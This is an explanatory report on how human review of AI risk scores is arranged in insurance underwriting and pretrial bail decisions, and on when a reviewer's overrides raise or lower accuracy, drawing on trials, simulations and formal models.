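# Human review of AI risk findings in insurance and law: how it is arranged and whether it adds accuracy

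## What a two-stage risk assessment is, and what "adding accuracy" means

In a two-stage risk assessment, software produces a finding about a person or a claim, and a human reviewer then interprets that finding and decides. Life insurers use these systems to price policies, health insurers use them to pay or deny claims, and courts in the United States use them to set conditions for releasing an arrested person before trial. The software ranges from machine-learning models to points formulas that a clerk could calculate by hand, and researchers call all of it AI. Its output, the risk finding, may be a score, a category, a flag or a recommendation, with or without reasons. The reviewer may be an underwriter, a claims physician, a court attorney or a judge. A decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is called an override.

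The usual argument for the second stage is that a person will catch the software's mistakes. Testing that argument requires carefully defining what counts as a mistake and choosing what to compare the software and reviewer working together with.

### Two cases

The American life insurer MassMutual uses a mortality model to score most of its applicants. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019), written from inside the company, gives the example of Carlos, a 55-year-old non-smoker. An applicant like Carlos completes a long digital health questionnaire and gives blood and urine samples. The model takes nearly sixty inputs from these and estimates his risk of dying within ten years. It then ranks him against applicants of the same sex, smoking status and five-year age band, giving him a score of 87 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher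 is healthier.

Cut-offs on that scale assign each score to a risk class, and the premium depends on the class. MassMutual chose cut-offs that would keep the share of applicants in each class the same, because it had set its prices based on those shares. If underwriters had been putting half of such men in the best class, Carlos's score of 87 would put him there too.

Thousands of automated rules then check the rest of the file, including prescription histories and driving records, which the model does not use. Suppose Carlos's driving record triggers a rule that bars him from the best class. An underwriter then opens the file and can override the rule, ask for more information, or confirm the rule and offer the worse class. The underwriter has limited room for judgment, because the offer still depends on the score and the rules can only make it worse. The insurer may not learn for decades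 whether Carlos was a good risk.

For the bail case, suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting while another charge against him is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, has never served a jail sentence, and missed one court date last year. Many American courts would score him with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses nine facts about age, charges and record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) publishes the points tables, so anyone can calculate the scores. For the risk of missing court, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date, and these four points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets five points, which also convert to a 4. He gets two points towards the violence flag, which is raised at four.

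A local grid converts the scores into a risk level or a recommendation that a judge can use. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, scores of 4 and 4 give Risk Level 4, and a violence flag would have raised it to 5. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. There, the formula leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money.

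Suppose the recommendation is cash bail. At the hearing the man's lawyer explains that he missed the earlier date because he was in hospital. That is private information, a relevant fact that the reviewer can see and the AI cannot: the formula gives two points for the missed date whatever the reason. The judge orders a signature bond, and the man comes back to court or he doesn't. (Had he stayed in jail for want of the money, nobody would have learned which, a difficulty known as selective labels.)

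### Prediction, finding and decision

Both cases involve a prediction, a finding and a decision, which are easy to confuse. The prediction is an estimate of how likely an event is. For the man arrested in the example, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) provides a figure from a study of 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. It reports that about 37% of defendants with his PSA score for missing court did miss it. The finding is the category or recommendation that results from applying a threshold someone has set to the prediction, such as Risk Level 4 or "cash bail". The decision is what the judge orders.

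Thresholds are set by policy. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* says the local grid should fit statutes, local policies and available resources, which are all separate from the facts about a defendant. Identical scores can therefore lead to different release conditions in different places, as Severson and colleagues point out. The policy can also change without changing the prediction. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts that the grid should never include detention or money bail. A court that follows this advice could not have a grid that recommends cash bail, but the defendant's predicted risk of missing court would stay the same.

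The decision can also depend on things other than risk. An insurer can accept a high risk at a high enough price. A judge setting bail weighs public safety against the drawbacks of jail, and a judge passing sentence also considers deterrence and what the offender deserves, as *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) stresses in its review of research on AI in criminal courts. So a judge who releases someone with a high risk score may still agree with the prediction. We can call that override a mistake only if we have a reference answer, meaning an outcome or an expert's label used to count decisions as right or wrong, and are sure the judge was trying to match it.

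### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a case the system flags where the bad event does not happen. A false negative is a case it passes where the event does happen. The New Mexico figures show how the two trade off. The share of defendants who missed court rose with every step of the score, from 10% at score 1 to just over half at score 6. Multiplying those rates by the number of people at each score gives the approximate counts below for a court that wants to flag people likely to miss a date.

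| Scores flagged as high risk | People flagged | False positives | False negatives | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,659 | 75.5% |
| 5 and 6 | 1,714 | 846 | 1,791 | 75.7% |
| 4 to 6 | 2,914 | 1,606 | 1,351 | 72.8% |
| 3 to 6 | 4,927 | 3,071 | 803 | 64.4% |

The last column is what people ordinarily mean by accuracy, but it is a poor guide. Because most defendants turn up, flagging nobody scores about as well as flagging the two riskiest groups. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 flags nearly a thousand more people who will miss court, but also more than two thousand more who won't. The data alone can't determine which row is best, because that depends on how bad it is to jail or burden someone needlessly compared with a defendant missing court.

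Researchers therefore often report a measure that needs no threshold, the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In New Mexico, the PSA's score for missing court had an AUC of 0.713, while its violence flag had an AUC of 0.584. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments that found values from 0.64 to 0.73.

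AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. Calibration is how closely the tool's stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Among people to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the event. A tool can rank well and still state every risk too high. The two New Mexico districts in the study had almost the same AUC for missed court, 0.704 and 0.700, so a judge could not have learned from the AUC that 35% of defendants missed court in one district and 21% in the other.

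Whether review adds accuracy also depends on which of the model's mistakes the reviewer sees. In presentations to a working group of the NAIC, the association of US state insurance commissioners, insurers indicated that human underwriters would review adverse decisions, while some programs would issue policies on the algorithm's recommendation alone. Under that arrangement, an underwriter can correct the error when the model rates a healthy applicant as too risky, but no one checks for sick applicants it has wrongly approved.

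### What the reviewer adds and what the AI adds

A human alone, an AI alone, or a human with AI can decide a case. "Does review help?" can therefore refer to two comparisons: human with AI against AI alone, which shows what the reviewer adds, and human with AI against human alone, which shows what the AI adds.

A person reviewing an AI's findings can be more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an underwriter working alone puts 70 of 100 applicants in the right class, a model working alone gets 80 right, and the underwriter who has seen the model's finding gets 76. That is six more than the underwriter gets alone, but four fewer than the model gets alone. Researchers call it augmentation when a human with AI does better than the human alone, and synergy when the combination does better than either alone. This example shows augmentation without synergy,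 and an insurer that cared only about correct classes would do best to use the model alone.

The Dane County trial had the opposite result. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the PSA recommendation to the judge did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions. The formula alone would have been worse than the judge, with or without the recommendation, at anticipating missed court dates and new violent offenses, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. The judge therefore added accuracy to the formula, but the trial detected no gain from giving the judge the formula's recommendation. These findings support both the case for human review and criticism of risk scores.

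Most research answers only one of the two questions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Individual results varied a great deal, so neither average can predict how well an underwriter or a judge would do with AI. When a study reports that "AI plus human" beat the human, it helps to check whether the experiment also tested the AI alone.

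Two kinds of reviewer error can reduce or erase the gains in accuracy. Automation bias is accepting a wrong AI finding when the reviewer would have judged the case correctly without it. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct finding. Automation bias is hard to detect from agreement rates because they don't show what the reviewer would have decided unaided. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in 76% of the cases where the judge saw it and 70% of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore accounts for about six percentage points of the agreement, although the 76% figure alone might suggest more deference.

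### Reasons for review besides accuracy

People also want a human reviewer for reasons that have little to do with error rates. They want someone to be responsible for the decision, a chance to be heard, and a way to contest the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, and the developers of the PSA insist that the tool does not replace a judge's discretion.

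These aims need separate arguments, because a system can serve them without becoming more accurate, and vice versa. For example, a judge who listens to every defendant but always follows the formula gives each of them a hearing of a sort without correcting any of the formula's errors. Some of the aims may not require a reviewer when the decision is made. Draft guidance from the NAIC (2024) concerns the information behind an adverse underwriting decision and a mechanism for correcting mistakes in the consumer's data, both of which an insurer could provide afterward. A follow-up to the MassMutual work, *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, presents a tool that explains the life score directly to consumers.

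Contesting a decision can also make it more accurate, as when an applicant gets a wrong diagnosis removed from the file. A reviewer with thirty seconds per file and no practical power to disagree can still take formal responsibility for a decision by signing it, but it is doubtful that the signature gives the applicant anything of value.

### The evidence from courts and from insurers

Courts have supplied much better evidence. Missed hearings and new arrests show up within months, and in Dane County researchers randomized whether the judge saw the PSA in 1,891 cases. Even so, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe that study as the first field trial of its kind, and the studies they review cover only a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. Most of those tools are simple statistical formulas, so the results may not apply to modern AI.

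Insurers have mostly compared AI alone with humans alone. In a simulation, Maier and colleagues ran some 650,000 MassMutual applications from 2000 to 2014 through a model and found that it would have chosen a healthiest class with 6% fewer deaths than the one underwriters chose. Their figures hint that the model and the underwriters could do better together. With mortality in the underwriters' best non-smoking class set at 100, mortality was 84 among applicants whom both put in the best class. It was 177 among those whom the model rated best and the underwriters rated below standard, so the underwriters, who also read prescription, driving and financial records, had evidently noticed risks that the model missed. It was 226 in the reverse case, where the underwriters chose the best class and the model a substandard one, so each could have corrected the other. Maier and colleagues expected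 that combining the model with rules and manual oversight would do better still, but the simulation did not test this.

Life insurers check their accelerated programs, which let some applicants skip the usual medical tests. One method is to send a random sample through full underwriting anyway, and another is to audit policies after issue. The Society of Actuaries' *Accelerated Underwriting* estimates the extra mortality from misclassified applicants at 12% using random samples and 15% using audits. These checks compare a fast process with a slower one that has more human attention and more medical evidence, so they do not isolate the effect of human review.

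There is less evidence for newer systems. *Governing the Edge* (2026) presents an AI underwriting system for commercial property and casualty insurance that refers cases to a person when its confidence score falls below 0.80, and tests it on 20 synthetic scenarios. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) also uses synthetic applications, for small-business policies. Synthetic applicants never file claims, so these tests cannot check decisions against real losses. Accelerated underwriting is nevertheless already common. In a survey of thirty US life insurers by the reinsurer Gen Re (2025), an average of 59% of individual applications qualified for it.

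## When a second judgement can raise accuracy

A reviewer can change the accuracy of decisions only by overriding the AI. In a yes/no decision, such as whether to pay a claim, an override either corrects a wrong finding or spoils a right one. Review therefore does better than the AI alone if more than half of the overrides are right, which is harder to achieve the more accurate the AI is.

### The override formula

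Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right findings that the reviewer spoils. The AI's errors make up 1 − *a* of all cases, so:

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

Review helps when the gain in the middle is larger than the loss at the end, which means:

*c* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

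Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. If a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors and makes 5% of its right findings wrong, they fix 40 claims and spoil 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If they spoiled only 3% of the right findings, they would lose 27 claims instead of 45, and accuracy would rise to 91.3%. Because this AI has nine times as many right findings as wrong ones, a reviewer raises accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong finding as a right one.

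*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition for chains of language models, where one model answers again after seeing another's work. The break-even ratio rises from 3 when the first answers are 75% accurate to 19 when they are 95% accurate. The table shows what happens when the first reviewer above (*c* = 40%, *w* = 5%) checks 1,000 findings from each of four AIs.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Right findings spoiled | AI with reviewer | Highest *w* at which review breaks even |
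|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | 4.4% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% | 0.8% |

This reviewer raises accuracy if the AI is right less than about 89% of the time and lowers it if the AI is right more often. To improve on the best AI in the table, the reviewer would have to change fewer than one in 120 of its right findings to wrong ones while still correcting 40% of its errors.

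Doctors in one experiment had similar rates. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyzed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool that was right 73% of the time. The published counts imply that they corrected 42% of its errors and changed 5.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 80%. If they kept the same rates with a better tool, their changes would lower accuracy once the tool was right more than 88% of the time.

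Two of the other studies used simulated AIs that were each right 80% of the time. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors but changed 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI overall. Clinicians rating ulcerative colitis corrected 63% of the errors but changed only 10% of the right answers to wrong ones, and were four points more accurate than the AI. The radiologists lost accuracy because they overrode right answers twice as often as the clinicians did, not because they caught fewer errors.

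*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that on well-specified tasks AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in a year or two. An insurer that found its reviewers helpful with one model would therefore need to test whether they still help with the next.

Forecasts of what people will do are different because nobody can know some of the things that determine the outcome. In the New Mexico data, no threshold on the PSA's score for missing court classified more than about 76% of defendants correctly. At that accuracy, the break-even ratio is only about 3, which makes the reviewer's task look easier. But a judge can't spot an error caused by bad luck on the morning of the hearing, so *c* may also be low.

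### When some errors are worse than others

The formula counts all errors equally, but an insurer might consider wrongly denying a claim three times as bad as wrongly paying one. The table gives hypothetical results for two reviewers who each check 1,000 findings from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each reviewer corrects 40 errors. Reviewer A, who tends to side with patients, overturns 45 correct findings, and Reviewer B, who tends to deny claims, overturns 27.

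| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials reversed | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong payments stopped | 5 | 35 |
| Right denials turned into wrong payments | 40 | 2 |
| Right payments turned into wrong denials | 5 | 25 |
| Change in number of errors | +5 | −13 |
| Change in harm, counting a wrong denial as 3 | −55 | +27 |

Reviewer A is worth having despite making the system less accurate, while Reviewer B raises accuracy but does more harm than good. Both verdicts would be reversed if all errors were weighted equally, so knowing that review "improved accuracy" isn't enough to tell whether it was beneficial overall.

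How much weight to give false alarms and missed risks depends on the setting. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that in laboratory safety a false alarm is a nuisance, while a missed hazard can be a catastrophe. In a bail hearing, however, a false alarm can jail someone who would have come back to court.

The reviewer's time also costs money. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated tasks of varying complexity and compared the economic value of using people, machines or both. Using both could be the best choice for complex tasks, but only if people and machines augmented each other. Otherwise it could be worse than using either alone, because the gain in performance didn't cover the extra cost.

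### Are two judges better than one?

People often defend human review by saying that two checks are safer than one. Radpour calculates that if a person spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, they both miss 6% (20% of 30%), so together they catch 94%. This is correct if their errors are independent and someone acts whenever either raises a flag, but it doesn't account for false alarms.

Suppose the person also flags 20% of harmless cases and the AI flags 30%. Acting on either flag would then affect 44% of harmless cases. If 100 of 1,000 cases are hazardous, this rule catches 94 hazards and raises 396 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 60%, well below the person's 80% and the AI's 70%. Requiring both flags cuts the false alarms to 54 but catches only 56 hazards. Its accuracy is 90.2%, barely above the 90% from never flagging anything. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both flags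 can be worthwhile when the condition is rare, and acting on either flag can be worthwhile when it is common.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror if jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not. But a person and an AI looking at the same file are unlikely to be independent, and when they disagree there is no majority, so someone has to choose between them. Always choosing the same one gives only that judge's accuracy, so any gain must come from knowing which to believe in a particular case.

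Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that any fixed rule for turning two judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no does worse than the less accurate judge on some set of cases, unless it effectively always follows the same judge. This applies to rules such as averaging the probabilities or following whoever is more confident.

Calibration describes a judge's record over all cases, but whether a second judgement raises accuracy depends on the cases where the two judges disagree. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 borrowers a 90% chance of repaying, and 90 of them repay. The AI is equally well calibrated whichever borrowers the reviewer disagrees about. But if the reviewer disagrees about only the ten who default, the AI is wrong in every disagreement, and if the reviewer disagrees about only ten who repay, the AI is right in every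 one.

The theorem means that a guarantee needs something more, such as independence or data on how the two judges' answers relate to each other and to the outcomes. It doesn't mean that combinations usually fail. The one exception it allows is a reviewer who overrides only when certain, and whose certainty is always justified. Such a reviewer can only help, because *w* is zero. This is the argument for having people catch obvious mistakes, such as a file that contains someone else's criminal record. In the literature, these are called "broken leg" cases, after the psychologist Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

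Researchers often call synergy "complementarity", and Campagner and colleagues give its exact conditions for yes/no decisions. The conditions apply when the final decision always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The combination is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the AI is usually wrong when the decision follows the person against it, and the person is usually wrong when the decision follows the AI against them. The first condition is the override test from the start of this section, and the second applies the same test to decisions that follow the AI.

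The average accuracy of a person and an algorithm is not enough to show whether combining their judgements will reduce error. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) construct three examples in which the person's average error is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. Each example has two equally common types of case. In the first, the person relies mainly on their own judgement for the type they judge worst, and the combined error is 0.79. In the other two, the person gives more weight to whichever of the two is more accurate on each type. The combined error is 0.53 in the second example and 0.45 in the third, so only the third combination beats the algorithm alone. In that example, the person's and the algorithm's strengths differ more sharply.

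Despite the overall gain in that last example, error rises from 0.35 to 0.46 on the type of case that the person had judged well alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that, in their model, synergy always leaves at least one group worse off than it was with the unaided human. An insurer could improve its average accuracy this way while making worse decisions about the applicants its underwriters had judged best on their own.

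### What makes overrides more often right

The clearest advantage a reviewer can have is private information, such as the hospital stay that explained a missed court date. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give other examples: a judge may see signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. But private information can raise *c* more than *w* only if it helps separate the AI's wrong findings from its right ones. A sympathetic story, though private, doesn't help if defendants who return to court are as likely to tell it as those who don't.

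It also helps if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study how a person can use an AI's forecasts without knowing exactly how good they are. If the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's, the two sets of forecasts can be combined in a way that is guaranteed to improve on the person's alone. If the errors tend to run in the same direction, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less precise person.

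Byun and Wilder then tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On a benchmark with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, and their cautious method of combining human and AI forecasts did no better than the best use of the human forecasts alone. For predictions about 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. They also told the models to argue against the obvious answer or look for what others had missed, but only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks made the correlation negative. Later models might add more to human forecasts, but high accuracy alone wouldn't show that they do.

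The third advantage is that some findings are quicker to check than to produce. An underwriter can confirm an AI's finding that an applicant takes insulin by looking at the prescription it points to, but has to read a whole 600-page medical file to confirm that nothing in it matters. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues similarly that, in policing, a person can judge whether a narrow tool's score makes sense in context, but may be able to find a mistake in a general-purpose AI's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out again, in which case using the AI saves no time.

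In some models of review, checking can do no harm. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that the reviewer either notices the AI's error and fixes it or accepts the AI's answer, so *w* is zero. This assumption is reasonable for labeling photographs, where a mistake is usually plain once someone looks, but much less so for predicting whether a defendant will return to court.

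### What makes review fail

A reviewer who overrides at random is equally likely to override right and wrong findings, so *c* equals *w*. This lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Real reviewers don't override at random, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that fatigue and a defendant's demeanor can influence a judge even though they provide little or no information about risk. Because such cues are vivid, a judge can easily mistake them for private information.

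*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

The clinical studies fit this explanation. In four of the seven, the final diagnoses were less accurate than the AI alone, and in all four the AI had been more accurate than the clinicians. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians who were wrong at first and kept their answer when the AI was right. Radiologists did this 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made clinicians more stubborn. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting a strong AI, but in each of the four studies, clinicians whose first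 answer was right kept it against a wrong AI about 85% of the time or more.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, instead makes reviewers override the AI less, so both *c* and *w* fall. A completely anchored reviewer accepts every AI finding, so accuracy is the same as without review. This wastes the reviewer's time and, if they would have been more accurate alone, their judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score without becoming more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened.

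Finally, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking highly accurate output can cost more rather than less. This worsens the problem shown in the first table, which held *c* at 40%. If the AI improved from 90% to 98% accuracy and the reviewer's correction rate, *c*, fell to 10%, the reviewer would correct only two errors in 1,000 cases, and spoiling more than about 0.2% of the right findings would lower overall accuracy.

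Paying reviewers for accuracy is expensive when the AI is rarely wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything from an AI with a 2% error rate is right 98% of the time, so careful work earns little extra. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 10% to 2% multiplies that lower bound by five. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy also require payments that grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Planting known errors and paying a bonus for catching them avoids this, because the bonus doesn't depend on how often the AI itself makes mistakes.

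If reviewers also overrate the AI, improving it can make the final result worse. In the first table, where the rates of correcting and spoiling were fixed, a better AI still produced a better final result, even when the reviewer did harm. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to give each task. Joint performance rises as the AI improves if workers judge its ability correctly, but those who overrate it can cut their effort so much that, over some range, a better AI leads to worse joint performance.

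Errors are easier to guard against when people can anticipate them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look. An insurer or court can also send people only the cases where the AI is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest added almost no accuracy.

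## Ways of arranging the human review

A reviewer can correct an error only if the case reaches them while they can still change the decision. The table lists seven ways of arranging the review. An insurer or court can combine them. For example, an insurer can send an underwriter only the uncertain applications and limit how far the underwriter can change the price.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees, and when | Errors the reviewer can catch |
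|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on every case | The file and the AI's finding together, before deciding | Any |
| Reviewer judges first | The file, then the AI's finding, before a final decision | Any, including the reviewer's own first mistakes |
| Referral | Only cases that a rule selects, usually uncertain or costly ones | Those in the selected cases |
| Review of adverse findings | Only denials or high-risk ratings, before they take effect | Wrong denials, but not wrong approvals |
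| Limited overrides | Whatever the rest of the arrangement provides | Those the reviewer has the power to correct |
| Second AI as critic | A recommendation revised after another AI's criticism | Those that remain after the revision |
| Audit | A sample of finished decisions | Any in the sample, though sometimes too late to help |

### Review of every case

Dane County's judge saw the PSA's recommendation alongside the rest of the file. Under this arrangement, the reviewer could catch any error but spends most of the time on cases the AI already had right. The result also depends on how the software presents its finding. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing the AI's displayed confidence changed people's judgments. In another, people did better when they learned that the AI had passed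 them the case but did not see its prediction. An insurer may therefore change its error rate by redesigning the underwriter's screen, without changing the model.

If reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's finding, the insurer or court can count how often the finding led a reviewer to abandon a right answer. But each reviewer has to work through every file in full, and the clinical studies suggested that committing to an answer may make reviewers slow to change it.

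*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering game that paired 23 expert players with 16 AI agents over 24 matches. Players and AI together did better than either alone. Players missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to use a correct suggestion and followed a misleading one 1.7% of the time. But when an AI suggestion agreed with a player's own wrong first answer, the share of correct suggestions they missed rose to 64.5%, apparently because the agreement persuaded them.

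### Sending only some cases to a person

An insurer with thousands of claims a day can't have a physician read them all. It can refer a case to a person when the expected gain exceeds the cost of review:

(chance that the reviewer would be right − chance that the AI is right) × cost of a wrong decision > cost of review

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same rule in terms of expected loss and a consultation fee. Suppose a review costs $60 and a wrong decision on a claim costs $2,000. The insurer should refer the claim if review would raise the chance of a right decision by more than three percentage points. If a wrong decision would cost $60,000, the threshold falls to a tenth of a percentage point, so it can make sense to send large claims to a person even when the AI is fairly sure.

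The AI's uncertainty is not enough to justify referring a case to a person. If neither the AI nor the judge can tell whether a defendant will come back to court, sending the case to the judge doesn't improve accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online recruits questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time, so handing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

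Methods called learning to defer try to estimate the gain directly. In the founding papers, Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a policy that chooses between the model's prediction and an expert's. Such a policy can learn from past cases that record the outcome and both answers. It then refers new cases to the expert if they resemble those in which the expert did better. Selective labels make such records hard for a court to assemble.

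*To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) drops the earlier assumption of a fixed review cost, which is unrealistic when reviewers are scarce because each referral makes other claims wait longer. It lets the cost depend on the backlog, so a claim might be worth reviewing on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

Giving the whole decision to either the model or the expert can also waste what the other knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four possible answers. A model that sees only a patient's vital signs can narrow the answers to two and must then guess, so it is right half the time. If an expert adds one fact from the patient's oral history, the model is right every time. In the bail example, someone could ask the man why he missed his earlier court date and add his answer to the file, without taking over the assessment. The cost test still applies to this extra information.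 *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a bank that can pay for an account's transaction history or a device report before deciding whether a payment is fraudulent, and should do so only if the expected gain in accuracy covers the fee.

Gao and colleagues tested case-by-case selection with real radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. Their policy chose whether to use the AI's probability, an unaided radiologist's, or that of a radiologist who had seen the AI's. They trained it on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65 others. The score is one minus the average gap between the stated probability and the correct answer, so higher is better. These are the results when consulting a radiologist costs nothing:

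| Condition | AI alone | Radiologist with AI on every X-ray | Chosen case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality (heart and central chest) | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

For airspace opacity, radiologists improved results considerably, and choosing when to consult them improved results slightly further. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, having a radiologist review every X-ray did worse than the AI alone. The policy sent 79% of those cases to a radiologist and only matched the AI. When Gao and colleagues set a penalty of 0.02 per consultation on the same scale, the policy still sent 54% of cases to a radiologist for airspace opacity, but fewer than 2% for the other condition. At a penalty of 0.10, it sent none. With only 65 test X-rays, the exact figures are uncertain, but they illustrate why an insurer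 shouldn't assume that a reviewer who helps with one kind of claim will help with another.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Most referral systems rely on some measure of the AI's confidence, and referral fails if the AI is as confident when wrong as when right. Xu and colleagues found this with GPT-5-mini, which alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly. People were right and the model wrong on another 8.9%, so perfect referral would have reached about 78%, but referral based on confidence reached 69.3%. Gor and colleagues also found that when players and AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide to which was right.

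When Xu and colleagues gave people the model's two most likely answers with explanations, human accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's. Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions, and their improvement on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, but newer and larger models also differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions in fields including law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and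 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

These rates matter for referral even when a model knows a great deal. The October scores imply that, out of 1,000 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would get 580 right and about 46 wrong, while Claude Opus 5.5 would get about 650 right and 170 wrong. If an organization sent a person only the questions a model didn't fully answer, it would miss nearly four times as many errors with Claude, the more knowledgeable of the two. The test covers recall of facts, though, and a model may behave differently when it can read the evidence in a claim file.

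A referral rule is safer to rely on if it has first been checked against human judgments. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one AI drafts an answer, another scores it, and the first revises it until the score passes a threshold or the attempts run out. Answers that never pass go to an expert. A passing answer can still be wrong, since the scoring AI may overlook a figure from the wrong year. Cho and Sun show that raising the threshold does not necessarily lower the error rate among the answers that pass.

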